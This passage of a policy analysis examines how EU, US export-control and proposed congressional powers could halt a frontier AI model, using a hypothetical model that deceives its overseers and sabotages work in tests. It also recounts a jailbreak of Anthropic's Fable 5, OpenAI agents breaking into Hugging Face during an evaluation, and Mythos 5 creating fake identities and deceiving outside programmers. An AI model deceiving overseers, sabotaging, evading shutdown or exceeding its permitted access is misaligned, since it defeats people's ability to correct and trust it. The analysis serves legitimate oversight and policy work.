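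The Act sets few deadlines for the Commission, so any estimate of the timing is partly guesswork. The table gives a quick and a slower case for the example model, assuming the powers apply to it and that the AI Office already knows about the 20 failures.

| Step | Quick case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Skipped | 30 days |
| Request for information | Skipped | 30 days |
| Consulting the board and getting access | 7 days | 21 days |
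| Evaluation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Hearing the developer | 14 days | 45 days |
| Writing and adopting the measure | 7 days | 30 days |
| Total | 58 days | 216 days |

The 14 days for hearing the developer come from the EU's market surveillance law, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond except in urgent cases. The AI Act gives model developers the same right. The other figures are rough guesses.

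Even in the quick case, the order would come four weeks after the planned release. A model that deceived or sabotaged twice a day would do so about 56 times in those four weeks, while one that did so once in 500 days probably wouldn't do so at all.

A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft described by PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) set the minimum at 14 days.

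The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission opened the case against X in December 2023, sent its first preliminary findings nearly seven months later, and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025.

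The Commission got a much faster result with TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. On April 22, 2024, it opened proceedings over the risk of addiction, especially for children, and threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU as an interim measure. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then committed to withdrawing the rewards program from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, 105 days after the case began.

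The AI Office would presumably hope that the threat of an interim order would likewise persuade the developer of the example model to hold it back during negotiations. But the threat would be weaker because the AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, does not expressly allow interim measures. The developer would also have more to lose than TikTok did, since it would be keeping its newest model out of a market of about 450 million people, whereas the rewards were a minor feature of TikTok's business.

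## Stopping a model under existing US law: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in June 2026 its government used export-control law to take two models offline. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide less than five hours after receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. Export-control law governs what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. It is doubtful whether that law covers the use of a model that never leaves American servers, and no court has ruled on the question.

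### The Amazon finding and the letter of June 12

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

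Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's filters. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government then worked hurriedly for about 24 hours, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

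Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States, so the order applied to a customer in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Willful violations of export-control law can carry up to 20 years in prison.

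Anthropic cut off all users of both models because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. Simon Willison, a programmer, had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model answered until 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, according to his log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's older models stayed online.

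### Two accounts of the evidence

The government has not published its evidence, and the two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official complained that the company's handling of the flaw had damaged the government's trust.

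Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Both accounts could be mostly true. Officials may have asked for a fix that Friday, and Anthropic may have seen nothing serious to fix. But Reuters reports that the administration first contacted the company on the day of the letter, so Anthropic probably had only hours to respond. In the letter, Lutnick cited a general risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. The letter came without written evidence, and Anthropic got no hearing.

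The public evidence about the flaw itself favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same attack demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But the company's first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had written any attack code. Its tests also show only that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and a skilled attacker might have got more from Fable 5 with the same method. Anthropic says the method unlocked none of the model's special abilities, but officials who had known about it for a day couldn't be sure of that.

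### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and it also allowed access for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The controls remained in force for Fable 5 and for every organization the letter did not cover, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

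Lutnick removed the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. The stated reason was that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed a license to do so.

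By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The company also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers;
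- prompt reports of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of these commitments continued existing work, and it is unclear which of them the government had demanded. Maldonado (2026) objects in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that private letters settled the dispute without a published standard for what had triggered the order or what would satisfy the government. Other developers therefore can't learn from the case how to avoid such an order. None of the commitments specifically concerns misalignment, although early access could help officials test for it.

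### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without public notice or comment. Before the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They usually concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

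Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the fear of foreign military use, given the models' reported hacking ability. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. The government could reply that a rule limited to certain countries could miss a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a Canadian customer.

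Export law also covers some disclosures inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the US counts as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats the design as exported to China.

How this rule applies to AI depends on what the company is said to have exported. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix a fault. An answer might qualify if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software. However, Lutnick's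 letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

The government therefore needed access to count as an export, but its own earlier positions suggest that it does not. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took the view that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau distinguished potential access to technology from its release in a 2016 rule. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

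The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce many of a model's abilities, giving access to the model is somewhat like giving away the technology. According to the Harvard analysis, this argument would probably not persuade a court. With enough work, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

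Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and examine the technical merits later. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that courts would reject the order, since they give the government considerable leeway on national security. Still, the legal argument for controlling what customers can use seems weak, and much weaker than the argument for controlling which employees can handle the weights.

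### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The first lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 the company sued in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

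Legion argued that neither the Export Control Reform Act nor any other law the government might cite authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this argument the most consequential part of the case, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion needed arguments of this kind because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

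The court never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on July 31. The Commerce Department can therefore send another developer the same kind of letter and may again withdraw it before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

### Other federal powers

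In a different dispute with Anthropic, the government raised the Defense Production Act as a way to make the company provide a model rather than withhold one. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that the government might use the act to make the company supply Claude without those limits.

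The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, but it probably could not stop a domestic release. A lawyer might argue that the president could assign a developer's computers to defense work so that it could not launch a new model. However, the act bars the president from using this power to control the general distribution of a material unless it is scarce and critical to defense, and a model that can serve millions of people at once is hardly scarce.

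The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block certain foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury has used it to ban some cloud services for Russia, which may be a reason to prefer it to export law for cutting off remote users. But the act protects trade in "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Supreme Court's tariff decision makes ambitious uses of the act riskier. The act also requires a foreign interest in the transaction, which an American developer's sale to an American customer normally lacks, so it could not stop a purely domestic release either.

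The government can also refuse to buy a company's products. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in early March. The law behind that designation applies to suppliers of sensitive government systems, so a developer excluded under it can still sell its model to everyone else.

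Hegseth's ban on contractors went much further and could have driven away many private customers. The government later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the Pentagon had misused the supply-chain law. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to fight the ruling. A separate case over a designation under a different rule was still pending in a Washington appeals court, which had declined in April to suspend that designation.

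Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Unless officials can show real urgency, they must disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company answer it, at least in writing. One of the Pentagon's main fears was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin noted that Anthropic could easily have cleared this up by explaining that it has no access to the models once the military has installed them. The ruling doesn't cover the June export order, but a developer facing a similar letter would probably argue that it deserves the same chance to respond.

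### Retaliation and security

Many people suspected that the June order was another punishment for Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls selectively to a "disfavored firm". According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Lin later ruled that some of the same officials had retaliated against Anthropic a few months before the order, which makes the suspicion more credible.

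There is also evidence of a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success. Anthropic had itself said that Mythos was too dangerous for wide release, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company's own publicity had provided the legal justification for the order. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the Pentagon, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The government lifted the order against Anthropic after 18 days, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt the company.

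Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote on the first night that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. It may have been some of both. Officials could have been sincerely worried, but they might have given a company they liked another weekend to fix the problem. Written findings would have let outsiders judge whether the evidence justified the order, though they would not have revealed anyone's motives.

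### Rasser's proposed alternative

Martijn Rasser, a technology policy specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that the order was badly made even if the government was right about the jailbreak. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI, and its private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown with no independent check that the public could see. Rasser responds to the common worry that companies would capture an AI regulator by arguing that they can influence the present system more easily, because the outcome may depend on which chief executive can reach which cabinet secretary.

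He separates the job of evaluating a model from the legal authority to act on the result, and wants Congress to provide both. A new agency built around CAISI would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. If a serious threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published or filed a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review its decisions.

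The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a high-risk ability with weak safeguards could justify restricting access until the developer fixed them. Maldonado similarly suggests first giving the company a confidential report and a fixed time to repair its safeguards. The partial return of Mythos 5 shows that intermediate measures were possible and would have spared most customers, including hospitals and researchers, according to British lawmakers whom Maldonado cites.

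Rasser defends the 72-hour deadline because the agency would only check a specific claim against tests it had already done. The deadline seems realistic for a jailbreak, because testers can repeat the technique and see whether other models give the same help, but less realistic for misalignment. In 72 hours testers could confirm that a model sometimes deceives its overseers, which might justify a temporary order. But the 30 days allowed for a final decision would often be too few to find out why it does so, as UK AISI's 87-day investigation of Mythos 5 suggests.

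### The example model under these powers

Commerce officials could send the example model's developer an "is informed" letter today. Unlike the European Commission, they would not have to consider whether the model was already on the market. The June order came after release, but its legal theory did not depend on release.

Finding a reason that fits the law would be harder. Lutnick feared that foreign military-intelligence services would misuse two models with exceptional hacking skills. The example model's deception and sabotage don't make it more useful to those services. If it also had unusual hacking skills, officials could cite those in the letter without mentioning the deception. If its hacking skills were average, they would have to argue that it was an emerging technology essential to national security. That argument might apply to almost any frontier model, and it has little to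 do with whether the model is safe.

The letter might also fail to stop the release. Anthropic cut off American users only because it could not sort its users by nationality in an evening. The example model's developer would have 30 days to set up identity checks, and could then release the model on schedule to American citizens and permanent residents. The model could deceive and sabotage within the United States while the developer fully complied with the order. Checking millions of users would be expensive and unpopular, so the developer might choose to delay or negotiate, but the order would not require it to.

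With 30 days left before the release, officials would also find it harder than in June to claim that they had no time for notice and a hearing. They could send the developer the test results, give it a week to reply in writing and still have time to act.

The strongest legal argument has an odd result when applied to a developer's internal use of its model. A license requirement for the weights could prevent the developer's foreign employees from working with the model, including any who were investigating its 20 failures, while their American colleagues could still use it to build the next model.

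## Bills in Congress that would create a power to stop a model

On July 23, 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a federal official stop a frontier model without relying on trade law. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Neither had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act could cover a model that has harmed nobody if officials can show that it might cause a catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to a model that has already misbehaved outside a test, but it doesn't require a risk of catastrophe.

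### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released the draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

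The draft relied on published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it. The summary lists no power to issue emergency orders. That power appeared seven weeks later in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

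### How an emergency order would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the company has no revenue. The example model is above that threshold, so the power would also cover its developer's internal use, which European law mostly does not reach.

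The Secretary could shut a model down completely, or restrict it only for certain users or purposes, or only while it lacks specified safeguards. For instance, the Secretary could forbid the example model's release and bar the developer from using it to write code, but let engineers keep studying its 20 failures. Unless the Secretary specifies otherwise in the order, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

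Every case would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why the risk left no time for that. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The developer would get all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase. In federal rules for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, so the government's burden of proof might be light.

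A final order would need a full written finding and last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, it would have to apply them before making the finding.

The deadlines leave the Secretary little time to issue a final order. If a developer requested a hearing on day 10 and got a decision on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. If there was still no decision on day 45, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary couldn't issue a final one. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order unless the facts were materially different.

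If officials learned of the example model's failures today, gave the developer a week to respond and then issued a provisional order, the Secretary could keep the model off the market until day 142, 112 days after its planned release. This assumes the longest hearing schedule and one final order. UK AISI took 87 days to publish its analysis of Mythos 5. An investigation of that length would fit within that period, so officials might know why the model deceives its overseers before they had to decide whether to renew the order.

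Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A willful violation would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent. In the earlier calculation, a halt cost the developer and its customers $50 million a day, so a company that considered only money might prefer to pay the fine.

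A developer couldn't ask a court to review a provisional order until a final order followed, unless it argued that section 8 or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it. If the Secretary issued a provisional order and withdrew it as quickly as the June order against Anthropic was withdrawn, no court would decide whether the order had complied with the statute.

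### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another route, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

Whether this would have prevented the June export order depends on why officials issued it. The cyberweapon that David Sacks described sounds like a catastrophic risk, but officials could present the foreign military use in Lutnick's letter as an ordinary export concern. The clause applies to actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a court could consider reasons not given in the letter, but it would need evidence of the officials' real reason.

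The clause also leaves an odd gap, because section 8 wouldn't apply to a danger too small to count as catastrophic. Officials could still try export controls against such a danger, without following the careful procedure required for the worst ones.

Anthropic's main defense in June, that other public models could do the same thing, would be weaker under this bill. The bill excludes risks from information only if people can already get it from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic might still have argued that Fable 5 fell outside a separate clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available".

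### Applying section 8 to the example model

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
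- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could act before anyone has been hurt. The word "imminent" is also less restrictive than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that could cause a disaster next year may pose a risk today, so on a literal reading almost any catastrophic risk is imminent. That reading seems stronger, because courts usually follow a law's own definitions, and because the bill normally requires notice and time to fix the problem, which would make little sense if every imminent risk were hours away. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant the word to have some effect.

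The required size of the harm is a bigger obstacle. A model that deceives its overseers could count as evading the developer's control, but officials would have to explain how this might lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They probably couldn't do that if the 20 failures were lies about skipped checks. If the model had planted malicious code, officials could point to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and cost an estimated $10 billion worldwide. But much of that cost was lost business, which might not count as damage to property.

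The single-incident requirement leaves out models that frequently do moderate damage. If the example model sabotaged something twice a day after release, and each act cost $10 million, the damage would exceed $7 billion in a year, but no one incident would come close to $1 billion.

The bill sets no minimum probability either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion incident has an expected cost of $1 million, which may or may not be "material". If the possible harm were $100 billion, the same chance would have an expected cost of $100 million, and officials would have a much better argument that it is material.

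Section 8 could therefore cover the example model, but officials would need evidence of what its failures might lead to as well as how often they happen. Testers could help by building scenarios in which the model has a chance to cause serious damage, such as by tampering with software that hospitals use.

### Failures that happen only in tests

The Secretary could rely on test results for an emergency order, but might not learn about them in time. Under a separate part of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty doesn't apply to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". All 20 of the example model's failures happened in evaluations of that kind, so its developer wouldn't have to report them as incidents.

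The Secretary might hear of them in other ways. Every frontier developer would have to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments for a new model, but could wait until the day of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to report on risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that assesses the developer's safety measures. If this organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. No outside body would have that duty for smaller developers.

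The exclusion has a good purpose, since a duty to report every test failure would discourage harsh testing. But Congress could require developers to report serious failures confidentially before release, without penalizing them for those failures.

The exclusion also depends on the test's purpose. When Mythos 5 created fake identities in July, UK AISI was testing its hacking skill, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. But this reporting duty covers deception of the developer, and the model had deceived outside programmers. Anthropic might instead have had to report the incident as a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define.

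### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu argues that the June order against Anthropic shows why the bill is needed, because officials had to use a trade tool without defined risk thresholds or intermediate options.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to restrict or shut down their most advanced systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to take proportionate action after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

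- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these kinds of incident requires any harm, and its thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. The bill also describes misalignment more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, and its fourth kind of incident is close to the definition of misalignment.

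But the incident must have already happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a broader power than the bill's text does, to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill asks the department to consider requiring companies to have tools for responding to a "credible risk" of an incident, but officials couldn't order a company to use them until an incident had occurred.

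The example model's 20 failures wouldn't count because they all happened in tests, but its internal use might produce an incident that does. Suppose the developer's staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, and one task each day resembles the test scenarios. The model would then deceive or sabotage about once every 50 days, with a 45% chance of at least one failure in the 30 days before release. Someone would also have to notice the incident, which is hard when the model is hiding something. The developer would then have 15 days to report it.

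The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers unreleased models. It applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt until the calendar year after it earned that much. If it means advanced AI systems in general, a large developer's unreleased models could be covered. The department would have to update these definitions every year and could settle the question.

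The bill covers only systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, so falling prices could exclude the example model. If a rented chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $111 million. At $1.50 an hour, they cost about $83 million.

The exclusion for testing could cover the incident that made the bill seem urgent, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Mythos 5 incident also happened during a test. The government could reasonably argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model attacks outsiders, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". Congress could avoid the dispute by limiting the exclusion to behavior that affects nobody outside the test.

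| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk, with no harm required | Covered incident that has already occurred outside testing |
| Decider | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final order, renewable | None |
| Internal use | Expressly covered | Not mentioned, though a shutdown order would probably include it |
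| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | $20 million a day |
| Appeal | Hearing within 30 days of a request; court review only after a final order | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours, decided within five days; petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order |

Each bill lacks something useful that the other has. The Kill Switch Act offers quicker access to a court, but its orders have no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act has expiry dates and lets officials act on a forecast, but only a forecast of catastrophe. To cover the example model more securely, a bill might allow a short provisional order when realistic tests show that a model repeatedly deceives its overseers, and require evidence of serious possible harm before a longer order.

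The two bills could conflict if both passed as written. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. If the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model after a frightening incident, the developer could argue that the real reason was the risk of something worse and that only Commerce could act on it.

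### Other proposals

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give the government access to a model 45 days before release. That would help make up for the FRONTIER Act's lack of early information. Officials would already have had the example model for 15 days when its release was 30 days away. They could have repeated the 1,000 scenarios and started investigating the failures. But access alone wouldn't let them stop a release, so they would still need a power like the one in section 8 if the developer refused to wait.

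In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has been in talks on AI legislation with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a broad bipartisan safety bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline is not enough to determine whether the bill would cover the example model, because coverage depends on exact wording, as the two July bills show.

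### Blocking state laws

Preemption, the replacement of state law by federal law, is one of the main disputes over the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

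The case for preemption is that a developer sells the same model in every state, so several sets of audits and reports would cost more and might not make the model safer. The case against it is that states have passed safety laws while Congress has not. The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws than Section 9, but only for three years, whereas Section 9 has no end date.

Section 9 would also take away states' powers as soon as the bill became law, even though developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, which are among the duties meant to replace state law. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, the bill would not give the states their powers back. Congress could fix both problems by having each part of the preemption apply only while a federal duty is in force.

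Supporters can reply that states could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. These limits on preemption persuaded some critics. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, also had concerns about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Purser praised its narrower preemption but still wanted some improvements.

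Congress could create the stop power in section 8 without blocking any state law, because section 8 doesn't depend on section 9. The two are probably combined as a political bargain. Section 9 blocks state laws in three areas, and stop orders aren't among them, so a state might keep its power to halt a model. Section 9 would probably block a state license that depended on an outside audit.

### One official's decision

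The FRONTIER Act would give one political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce, a great deal of power. The Secretary would decide whether to issue an order, choose the officer who runs the hearing and make the final decision. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. An administration that disliked a company could use a provisional order to shut down its best model for 45 days.

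The bill includes safeguards that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, show the company the evidence and notify Congress within three days. The exclusivity clause would also remove some informal ways to pressure a developer. But the Secretary would only have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so a provisional order could lapse without the government ever announcing it.

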